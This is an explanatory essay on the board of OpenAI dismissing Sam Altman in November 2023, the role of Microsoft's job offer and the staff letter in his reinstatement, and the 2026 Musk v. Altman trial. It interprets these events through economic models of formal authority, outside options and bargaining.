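# Can a board dismiss a chief executive who can take the company's people elsewhere? OpenAI, Microsoft and the limits of removal

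## What could OpenAI's board do, and what was beyond its control?

A board of directors is the small group with final legal responsibility for a company or charity. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the organisation from day to day, and can also dismiss them. Dismissal is the most severe sanction a board has, but how severe it is in practice depends on where the chief executive goes next and who leaves with them.

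On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and within five days the board had taken him back. Much of the detailed evidence came out later, through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. The case went to trial in 2026.

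### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Musk and several others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founding papers, which accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, set up a Delaware corporation with no capital stock. OpenAI, Inc. therefore had no shareholders, who in an ordinary company elect the directors and can vote them out. Under its bylaws, the serving directors were the corporation's only members, and only the members could elect or remove a director. The board thus chose its own successors, and only the state officials who oversee charities had authority over it.

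Under OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws, officers, including the chief executive, serve "at the pleasure of the Board", which may remove any of them "with or without cause", subject to the terms of any employment contract. A majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. The directors had presumably amended some of this text by 2023, because it allows at most seven directors and OpenAI (2019) listed eight, but the voting rule seems to have stayed the same. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was Musk's expert witness, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. Shopifreaks is a trade newsletter and so a weak source on corporate law, but its account agrees with the 2016 text.

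Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With all six voting, a majority was four, so the outsiders needed one insider's vote. Sutskever sided with them. The vote to dismiss Altman was 4–0, according to trial coverage by Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site.

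By then most of OpenAI's work took place in a subsidiary of the charity. In 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than it could raise as a nonprofit, so it created this "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, 100 times for the first investors, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in an email that year that a cap that high was hardly a constraint. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The subsidiary's later operating agreement, which the critics of OpenAI's restructuring at Not For Private Gain quote, also puts the duty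 to the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the Charter declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and suggested that such statements may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided to dismiss Altman. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) explains that, as a general rule, directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its charitable purpose, even when that purpose is vague or the nonprofit owns a business worth far more than itself. So OpenAI's directors could lawfully make a decision that cost investors a great deal of money, provided they made it for the sake of the mission.

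Investors could not vote the directors out for dismissing Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a board seat, and venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had no say either, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, for *Fortune*. A Microsoft executive later described the arrangement under oath as "zero voting rights", according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case. Microsoft did have a licence to OpenAI's technology and the right to approve certain major decisions, including mergers and changes of structure, but GeekWire does not list the choice of chief executive among them.

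The arrangement has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and has held about a quarter of its shares since October 2025.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Enforcement here means a board's use of its powers to make a leader keep to the organisation's rules or mission, with dismissal as the last resort. For example, an amateur choir might exist to sing early church music, but its paid conductor keeps adding show tunes to the programme. The elected committee is enforcing the choir's mission at every step if it first asks the conductor privately to stop, then refuses to pay for the scores, and finally ends the conductor's contract.

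A choir's committee can replace its conductor because the choir's constitution gives it formal authority, the legal right to decide. Real authority is the ability to make a decision take effect, and it depends on whether other people cooperate. The committee learns how much real authority it has when it sees how many singers come to the new conductor's first rehearsal.

The two terms come from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its managers, and attributed the gap between the two kinds of authority to information. The superior may always overrule the subordinate. But learning enough to judge a proposal takes effort, and an uninformed superior does better to approve the subordinate's suggestion than to pick blindly and risk something worse. If she informs herself one time in five,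 she makes the real choice one time in five. The other four times, she keeps her full formal authority but approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends.

Toner and McCauley testified that nobody told them in advance about OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology, though he accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about it. If the directors did not know about the launch, they could not have stopped it. When the board dismissed Altman a year later, it said in the announcement published by OpenAI (2023) that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered them in doing their job.

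Even a board that knows all there is to know about its chief executive may make a decision that the staff will not accept. Aghion and Tirole leave out the possibility that the subordinate quits, because in their basic model the superior never picks a project that leaves the subordinate worse off, on average, than no project at all. They add that quitting matters again once the superior's choice may hurt the subordinate badly. A dismissal can badly hurt other staff as well as the person dismissed. An older definition, which they quote from the economist Herbert Simon, is more useful here. Simon says that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to choose what the worker does, but only within a certain range of choices, the worker's "area of acceptance". Dismissing the chief executive may fall outside that area for the staff.

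What a person or an organisation will accept depends on their outside option, which is the best alternative they have if the present relationship ends. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the textbook case of an academic economist who is negotiating pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another, similar one, and so has no reason to settle for less than that offer. The choir's conductor has an outside option if a choir across town is looking for a conductor, and the singers have one if that choir has room for them. The committee's outside option is the best replacement it could find by Tuesday.

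### What the company needed and the board did not own

Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, argues that managers get their authority over employees partly from the firm's ownership of assets. A machinist who needs the factory's lathe, for example, has a reason to do what the factory's manager asks. OpenAI's board controlled valuable assets, above all the trained models and the code, though Microsoft had a licence to use them. But much of what the company relied on was rented or was something no one can own.

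OpenAI had about 750 employees, according to Confino. All of them had signed the promise to put the Charter before their own money, but that promise did not oblige them to keep working under a new chief executive. Mass resignations would do more harm to an AI developer than to a water company, which would still have its pipes. An AI developer's prospects depend on its next model, and much of the knowledge of how to build it is in the heads of people who can resign. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that if the talent walks out, it "calls the whole enterprise into question", and wondered where the technology would then reside.

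OpenAI also needed compute, the specialised computing capacity required to train large models and run them for customers. It had rented this almost from the beginning, at first from Amazon and from late 2016 mainly from Microsoft. By 2023 it depended on one supplier, as its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later acknowledged in a post that GeekWire quotes. Confino called the power to withhold computing Microsoft's "trump card". That may be too strong, since a supplier under contract cannot simply cut off service, but the directors could hardly plan the company's next few years without Microsoft's goodwill.

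The board also could not make investors put in more money, although it was entitled to tell them that their profits came second. OpenAI had said from the outset of its capped-profit structure that it would need billions of dollars. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, agreed to up to $2 billion more in 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI could spend past investments, but future ones depended on investors' willingness to make them. The company's managers had felt that dependence before. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her a revenue target of $100 million for 2022 was important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming.

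Relationships are harder to list, because they belong to people. The filings that GeekWire read show Altman negotiating the first computing deal with Microsoft in 2016, pitching a bigger one to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in 2017, and assuring Microsoft's team in 2021 that OpenAI wanted to make Microsoft commercially successful. Musk's lawyers picked these documents to support his case, so they may exaggerate how much depended on Altman. Customers had less of a personal tie to him, but they would start looking at other suppliers if the service faltered or its future came into doubt. OpenAI took in about $2 billion from them in 2023.

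No board owns its employees or customers, and many firms rent their computers. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, says that AI start-ups differ in relying unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. OpenAI's dependence was also concentrated in one company. Microsoft rented it computers, had provided most of its funding, and could afford to hire its staff.

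### Why dismissal is unlike a fine or a veto

Boards have milder sanctions than dismissal. OpenAI's bylaws required the directors to review and approve the chief executive's pay, so they could have cut it or attached conditions to it. They could also have refused to authorise a contract or a product launch, if they heard of the plan in time. Neither measure would have required the staff to do anything new, because a pay cut leaves the chief executive in post and a veto leaves things as they were.

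The board could remove Altman by a vote of its directors, and he stopped being chief executive on 17 November whatever the staff thought of it. But a board that dismisses a leader to protect a mission wants the organisation to keep pursuing that mission under somebody else. For that to happen, the engineers have to take instructions from the successor, the supplier has to keep the computers running, and the investors have to stay interested.

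OpenAI's directors, whose duty is to humanity, might still reasonably prefer a ruined company to a badly led one, especially if they think its work is dangerous. A board that answers to shareholders could not easily reason this way. But the argument holds only if the work stops when the company fails. If the chief executive and most of the staff continue it at another firm, whose directors are not bound by OpenAI's Charter, the board would lose its control over the work without stopping it.

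The chief executive can see this too, well before any vote. The threat of dismissal constrains a chief executive only to the extent that the job is worth keeping. For someone in Altman's position, salary probably mattered less than the chance to build advanced AI with these colleagues and on computers of this size. If another company can offer all of that within days, the directors can still dismiss the chief executive, but it is no longer obvious what he or she has to fear from dismissal.

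## How was Altman's dismissal reversed in five days?

Only OpenAI's directors could reverse their dismissal of Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, after pressure from Altman, Microsoft and the staff, they had agreed to take him back. The order of events matters because the staff's threats to leave are evidence of different things depending on whether they came before or after Microsoft's offer of jobs. All times are Pacific unless marked otherwise.

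### Friday: a dismissal with almost no notice

The directors had decided to dismiss Altman by Thursday evening, when they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. She had less than a day to prepare. Microsoft learned only when Murati telephoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

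Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he had known nothing beforehand and was "pretty surprised, to say the least". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he thought a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". The known terms of the partnership did not oblige the directors to do so. Because they didn't, Microsoft, which OpenAI relied on for computing, had about 15 minutes to decide what to tell its own customers.

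At noon the directors told Altman, and OpenAI published the announcement straight away. A meeting of the whole staff followed at 2 p.m.

The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman and took away his seat on the board, but they announced that he would stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. He resigned a few hours later, becoming the first senior person to follow Altman out of the company. Some reports of the trial, including *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), wrongly state that the board fired both men.

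By the end of Friday, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned. In his weekend email, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". He gave no number and was presumably repeating what Altman or Brockman had told him. Some of those employees might also not have followed through, since it is easier to promise a popular boss that you will resign than to do it. But the researchers who resigned on Friday did so without a public offer from Microsoft to rely on.

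### Saturday: Microsoft drafts a company

At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a board call (it is unclear whose board he meant). "Good," Nadella wrote. "Call when done. I have one idea."

If they spoke, it was by phone, and the texts do not record what Nadella proposed. It was probably the plan in a detailed message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and most senior lawyer, which Nadella sent Altman at 8:25 that evening. Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary and were ready to file the papers when Washington State's company registry opened on Monday morning. It was to be called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "responsible artificial intelligence". Once the company was registered, Smith explained, Microsoft could fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". He wrote that Microsoft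 was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head".

Altman's whole reply was "kk", texting shorthand for "okay".

This exchange took place a little over 32 hours after the dismissal. On Saturday night Microsoft RAI Inc. was a set of unfiled documents, with no staff or money yet, although Microsoft at some point put the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. GeekWire therefore goes slightly too far in describing Microsoft as having established a subsidiary from scratch by then. Smith's "if" shows that he was describing a contingency. Luciano-Adams reports that internal documents shown in court also date the paperwork to 18 November, so there is little doubt that Microsoft began that early.

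The papers were useful to Altman even unfiled, because they gave him an outside option he could describe to colleagues in some detail. It was a named company, backed by one of the world's richest firms, that could open for business on Monday. He had this option while his return to OpenAI was still under discussion, so he could hold out for better terms than if he had nowhere else to go.

It is harder to tell what the directors knew on Saturday night. GeekWire reports no evidence from the court documents that they had heard of the subsidiary by then. If they had not, the plan could have affected them at this stage only by making Altman more confident.

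### Sunday night and Monday morning: first the offer, then the letter

Microsoft spent much of the weekend trying to reinstate Altman. Robison (2023) wrote in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a news report for *Fortune*, that it was reportedly still trying late on Sunday. But the directors confirmed on Sunday that Altman would not return, and they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the live-streaming site Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday morning.

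Nadella responded that night in a post on X. He wrote that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear. He also announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would be joining Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team". He promised to move quickly to give them the resources they needed, and Altman replied that "the mission continues".

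GeekWire dates this announcement to Sunday night, and Robison dates it to early Monday. Both are right, because it was already Monday in New York. *Fortune* published Robison's report at 3:46 a.m. Eastern time (12:46 a.m. in San Francisco), so Nadella must have posted before then.

The staff's letter to the directors came out later on Monday morning. More than 700 employees eventually signed it, threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They said they might join the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, and that Microsoft had assured them there were positions there for every OpenAI employee.

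The letter therefore came after the public offer, and the employees who signed it relied on that offer. The assurance of jobs for everyone must also have come before the letter, though its exact time is not known. Nadella's post had named only two people and unspecified "colleagues", which could have meant a dozen researchers or the entire company. Testimony in 2026 from both sides confirmed the wider promise. Nadella said he had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other employees who might leave, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, described an offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees.

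Because Microsoft's offer came before the letter, and everyone who signed could read in the text that a job was waiting, the signatures do not show how many people would have left OpenAI without that offer. Evidence on that question has to come from Friday and Saturday, in the first resignations and the pledges Scott mentioned, which involved fewer people, or at least fewer names.

Microsoft did not start the revolt. Staff were already resigning on Friday, and Nadella testified that he made the wider offer because employees were planning to quit en masse. Employees had told Altman that they would leave, which gave Microsoft a reason to offer them jobs. Once they had that offer, many more of them could risk putting the threat in writing.

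### Tuesday: the agreement

Shear spent part of Tuesday 21 November talking to the remaining directors. That morning Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish", and he later described the prospects for a five-member board as "reasonably positive". Altman and other insiders asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

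Under the eventual proposal, Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and the board would have three members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join Adam D'Angelo, who would remain on the board after voting for the dismissal four days earlier. Taylor would handle an investigation into how the dismissal came about.

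Altman did not much like these terms, but he wrote that he would accept them because "i want to save this", and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Smith worried that the plan left Altman's future in Summers's hands and called it "too risky", but it went ahead.

According to GeekWire, this framework emerged by evening. However, Altman's text thanking the Microsoft group for their "partnership and trust" is timestamped 2:38 p.m., so he probably regarded the matter as settled by mid-afternoon. OpenAI announced his return late that night. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, which is probably why many accounts give the date as 22 November.

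Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board (Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley), and D'Angelo remained. Taylor pointed out at the trial that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, as the bylaws required. The board therefore kept its formal authority to the end. No court or investor overruled the directors, and they used their own legal powers to reverse Friday's decision. Their reasons are disputed, although Toner testified that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus" for them.

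The agreement was also something of a compromise. Altman got his job back and most of his opponents left the board, but he and Brockman lost their own seats, and he had to submit to an investigation under a chairman he did not control.

### Why did Nadella make the offer?

Nadella has explained his actions under oath at least twice, first in a deposition (questioning by lawyers before a trial) and then in front of the jury on 11 May 2026. One of the two main reasons he gave was continuity for customers. Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models, and during those few days he tried to assure the businesses using them that the services would continue.

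His other reason was competition. If Altman and Brockman were going to leave OpenAI, Nadella wanted them at Microsoft rather than Google, Musk's company xAI or a new company of their own. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News. He also feared that more junior staff would "get picked off by these recruiters". In the deposition he called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave and "go to our competition".

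By his own account, Nadella would rather have had Altman running OpenAI than working for Microsoft, and his actions at the time support this. Microsoft pressed for Altman's reinstatement until the directors ruled it out, and Nadella took care to stay on good terms with Shear even when announcing the new team. The offer suited Microsoft either way, because it would get the researchers if the board refused to reinstate Altman and would have its partner back under a chief executive it knew if the board relented.

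Robison suggested at the time that Microsoft also needed good news before its shares began trading on Monday morning, a few hours after the directors had confirmed that Altman was gone for good. The reports of Nadella's testimony do not include the share price among his reasons, but the head of a listed company could hardly have forgotten about it. The timing of the announcement, close to midnight on a Sunday, also fits Robison's explanation well.

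Nadella testified that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", which seems hard to reconcile with offering every one of them another job. He may have meant that employees would be easier to send back to OpenAI if Microsoft had hired them together than if a dozen rivals had hired them separately. Toner testified that the offer instead made the staff's threats to leave more credible.

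Nadella also made his decision without knowing what Altman was supposed to have done. He testified that he could not get a clear answer from the directors, that he suspected jealousy or poor communication, and that the affair looked like "amateur city". The directors' reasons included what they called a "consistent pattern of lying". But without a clear explanation from them, Nadella had little reason to support the board, and Microsoft had many commercial reasons to side with Altman.

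This explanation holds whether or not Nadella wanted to overrule the board. His offer would have improved Altman's alternatives just as much if he had made it purely to protect Microsoft's customers.

### The evidence and the trial

Most of this detail came out in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2024 lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, and Microsoft of helping them. To support these claims, his lawyers argued that the November 2023 dismissal showed Altman's lack of candour, and they portrayed the reinstatement as a "coup" that Microsoft had helped to engineer.

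In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other and then file the ones that help it. The messages in GeekWire's account are exhibits from Musk's side, whose lawyers had no reason to file anything that made Microsoft look good. The messages are strong evidence of who wrote what, and at what minute, because the writers did not expect a jury to read them, but they are much weaker evidence of what happened by phone or in the directors' own discussions.

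The lawyers' selection of messages is evidence against a coup. Lawyers looking for proof that Microsoft had planned Altman's return in advance would surely have filed it if they had found it. The messages GeekWire describes from those days were all sent after the dismissal, and they suggest that people were improvising.

Witnesses testify under oath, and the other side's lawyers may cross-examine them, which discourages plain lies. But Nadella was describing his motives two and a half years after the events, when Musk was suing his company over its part in them. His account of what he wanted therefore deserves less weight than his texts, except where the texts or news reports from 2023 support it, as they do on his preference for returning Altman to OpenAI.

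The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had misused money he gave for a particular charitable purpose. The defendants replied, among other things, that he had sued too late. The law allowed him three years to sue, and they argued that OpenAI had spent his donations long before that period began. Musk answered that he realised what was going on only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

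On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that both claims were out of time. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, immediately accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of trust, because they had already found that Musk had sued too late.

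No court has decided whether Microsoft acted properly in those five days. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", while Microsoft told Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, that it welcomed the jury's decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely". Even a ruling on the merits might not have explained why the directors took Altman back, because the jurors could have decided whether Microsoft helped others to break a charitable trust without addressing that question.

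Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but there appears to be no public confirmation that he has. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

Musk has also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking antitrust law, which protects competition. Swift (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that both sides were already turning to a possible second phase of the trial on those claims. In *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported that Musk won an order in July that could lead the court to consider them, but noted that the judge was sceptical. She had said after the trial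 that there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry".

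## Why does a good alternative job weaken the power to dismiss?

A chief executive with an offer from another company can use it to ask for better terms, or can worry less about dismissal. Economists have studied the use of offers in bargaining more closely. One of their main results is that many outside offers should make no difference to the terms, which seems odd because people do get pay rises by showing their bosses job offers.

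### When an outside offer changes the terms

Suppose a company and its chief executive can produce 100 together and nothing apart, and must agree how to share it. They take turns proposing a split. Whoever hears a proposal can accept it or make a counter-proposal after a short delay, which both sides dislike equally. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two rational bargainers in this position agree at once on something close to 50 each. If each round's delay makes any sum worth a tenth less to both, the first proposer gets about 53 and the other about 47. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter.

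An executive may also have another job to go to. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) presents a rule that Ken Binmore had developed with Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Under this rule, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the person would get by staying. An executive with an option worth 30 can threaten to leave, but the company has no reason to believe the threat, since the executive would be giving up 50 to get 30. The split stays at 50–50. If the option is worth 70, the executive would leave rather than accept 50, so the company has to give the executive 70 and keeps 30. It need not give more, because at 70 the executive has no reason to go.

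In an older method, the Nash bargaining solution, even a small outside option affects the result. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950. Each side first gets its fallback (what it would have if the talks failed), and in a simple case like this one they divide the rest equally. Suppose there is 100 to divide and the company's fallback is 0. An executive with a fallback of 30 gets that 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. With a fallback of 70, the executive gets 85.

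The right method depends on how the talks can fail. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes bargainers who settle because they are impatient from those who settle because they fear the talks will break down. If they are only impatient, and leaving is a choice, an option worth 30 is irrelevant because nobody would choose it. But if an outside event could end the talks at any moment, the executive could end up with the 30 without choosing it. Its value then counts in every round, and the Nash split of 65 is the better prediction.

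The talks of November 2023 could have ended because Altman chose to go to Microsoft, or because rivals had hired too many of OpenAI's researchers in the meantime, as Nadella feared. The Microsoft job was therefore useful to Altman in the talks even if he liked it less than his old one.

The outcome also depends on who can walk out, and when. In the basic model, a bargainer can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If a bargainer can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses a proposal, they can threaten that the proposal is final. Binmore and colleagues report Shaked's finding that there is then more than one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by changing theirs alone). In some of these the other side believes the threat, and in others it doesn't. In *Opting Out* (2005), Sloof compared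 the two arrangements in a laboratory, and the results broadly supported the prediction that proposers do much better when they can walk out after a refusal. The letter from OpenAI's staff was a proposal of this kind, since the signatories threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

So far the outside offer has been a fixed sum, like the rival university's offer in Muthoo's example. But on the Saturday Altman had no fixed offer, only the name of an unregistered company and a promise of support. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study what happens when someone has to negotiate the outside option as well. In their model, a seller has one item and two possible buyers, and can switch between them after each failed round. Suppose the item is worth 100 to one buyer and 70 to the other. If everyone is patient and nobody's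 behaviour depends on earlier rounds, the seller sells to the buyer who values it more for about 70, as the simple rule predicts.

But if behaviour can depend on the past, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. Prices below 70 arise when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a disagreement, because the buyers then hardly compete. Prices above 70 arise when the keener buyer accepts a bad price to avoid a long wait while the seller haggles with the other buyer without reaching a deal. Abreu and Manea show that the simple rule holds again if both patterns are ruled out, and they leave researchers to judge whether ruling them out is reasonable in a given case.

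Over the weekend, OpenAI's directors could reasonably have thought that Altman would keep coming back to them whatever they said, because Microsoft itself was pressing for his reinstatement. That should have made the Microsoft job less useful to him as a bargaining tool, at least until Nadella announced it on Sunday night.

Experiments give the theory mixed support. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the theory's rule predicted people's agreements well compared with the Nash split. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the outside options together with the cost of delay, the risk of breakdown and who went first, and its results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to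 expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more where the theory predicted bigger differences. It is probably safe to conclude that a better alternative helps the person who has it, but not to rely on the exact shares the theory predicts.

An outside offer also makes it harder for a board to enforce its rules, even when the offer is too poor to win the executive a pay rise. An executive who gets 50 from the job would lose all 50 if dismissed with nowhere else to go, but only 20 if he or she had an alternative worth 30. Now suppose that breaking one of the board's rules is worth 25 to the executive, and that the board is certain to find out and dismiss him or her for it. The executive with no alternative obeys the rule, and the one with an alternative worth 30 breaks it, although both have the same pay and contract.

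### Why the owners cannot keep the talent

A board that dismisses its chief executive also has to consider what the company will have left. Hart and Moore (1991, published in a journal in 1994) analysed a similar problem for someone who lends money to an entrepreneur, in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*. The loan contract can entitle the lender to seize the project's equipment if the entrepreneur defaults, but it cannot hand over the entrepreneur's skills and knowledge, or "human capital", because the entrepreneur can always quit. Human capital is therefore inalienable, meaning that its owner cannot transfer it to anyone else.

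In one of their examples, a project earns 10 in each of two periods, and its equipment is worthless without the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur promises to repay 8 in each period and keep 2. The first promise is credible because the lender could otherwise seize the whole 10. But before the second period begins, the entrepreneur can threaten to quit unless the terms improve. The lender would be left with useless equipment, so they renegotiate and split the 10 equally. The second promise of 8 was therefore worth only 5 from the start. Lenders who understand this lend less, and some profitable projects never get the money they need.

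More generally, the lender in Hart and Moore's model gets either half of what the project would still earn with the entrepreneur or everything the assets would earn without the entrepreneur, whichever is larger. In another of their examples, the assets alone would earn 16. If the project would earn 34 with the entrepreneur, the lender gets half, which is 17. If it would earn only 30, half is 15, so the lender gets 16 instead.

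What the assets earn "without the entrepreneur" may include what they would earn with somebody else running them, after paying that person's wages. For a board, this is the value of the company under a successor. OpenAI's directors had trained models and code to offer a successor, much more than useless equipment. But Hart and Moore assume, in the lender's favour, that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the project's assets. If the entrepreneur in the two-period example had another job worth 7, the rule of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton would give the entrepreneur 7 of the second period's 10 and leave the lender with 3.

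In Hart and Moore's model, the entrepreneur leaves alone. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, try to explain why other people follow. They use the example of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, where investors tried to impose discipline by cutting the pay of the chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took important executives and clients with him. Rajan and Zingales suggest that these executives and clients had got used to working with Saatchi and would have been much less productive without him. He did not own the executives' talents or the clients' business, but he could take both away because they were worth more in combination with his own talents.

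On this view the real organisation is a group of people tied to some critical resource, and its boundaries may differ from the legal company's. The resource can be a machine, a patent, one person's ability or a team's way of working. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), an earlier article by the same economists, argues that firms can give people power by letting them own a critical resource or by letting them work with it. An owner has power even without learning anything, but someone who joins an important project gains power over it only by becoming good at the work.

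At a company like OpenAI, the chief executive and senior researchers decide who joins which project and who sees the latest results. Outside directors have the right to intervene in these decisions but rarely do. Over several years, this gives the managers a kind of power the directors lack, even though the bylaws haven't changed.

Rajan and Zingales thought that easier access to finance had made this worse for owners. A division's managers who once depended on the parent company's factory could now raise money and build their own. Advanced AI fits this only partly, because nobody can build a large computing cluster over a weekend, however much money they raise. This limit would help the board in most disputes with its researchers. But OpenAI rented its cluster from Microsoft, so the company that offered jobs to the staff also owned the machines they needed.

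The two economists say Saatchi's directors should have sought power much sooner, for instance by deciding who reported to whom and which executives dealt with which clients. They accept that this may not be worth doing, in which case the owners will have to give employees a larger share of the gains, perhaps as stock they receive only if they stay.

### Bargaining over who sits on the board

A valuable chief executive can also weaken the board long before any dispute. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models a board that uses the company's performance to revise its opinion of the chief executive's ability, then either finds a replacement or negotiates with the incumbent over pay and new directors. The board can later make an effort to learn more about the chief executive, and dismiss him or her if it doesn't like what it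 learns. Independent directors are more likely to make that effort, so the chief executive prefers less independent ones.

The chief executive's bargaining power in this model comes from seeming better than any likely successor, not from having a good job offer, though the same record of success tends to produce both. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, explain why the board gives way on independence more readily than on pay. Directors already think their board is about as independent as it should be, so a small reduction from that level makes little difference to them, whereas an extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. If the company does well for years, many small reductions might leave a board that seldom looks closely at its chief executive.

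The evidence that Adams and colleagues review is mostly consistent with this. Boone and colleagues found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares, but Baker and Gompers found no significant link between independence and length of service. Adams and colleagues stress that such patterns are hard to interpret because companies choose their boards in response to problems that researchers may not see.

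OpenAI's board was independent enough to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so he had evidently not bargained that independence away. The model better describes what happened four days later, when the two sides were settling who would sit on the board he would return to. He did not get everything he wanted, but he was negotiating over his future supervisors while most of the staff were threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

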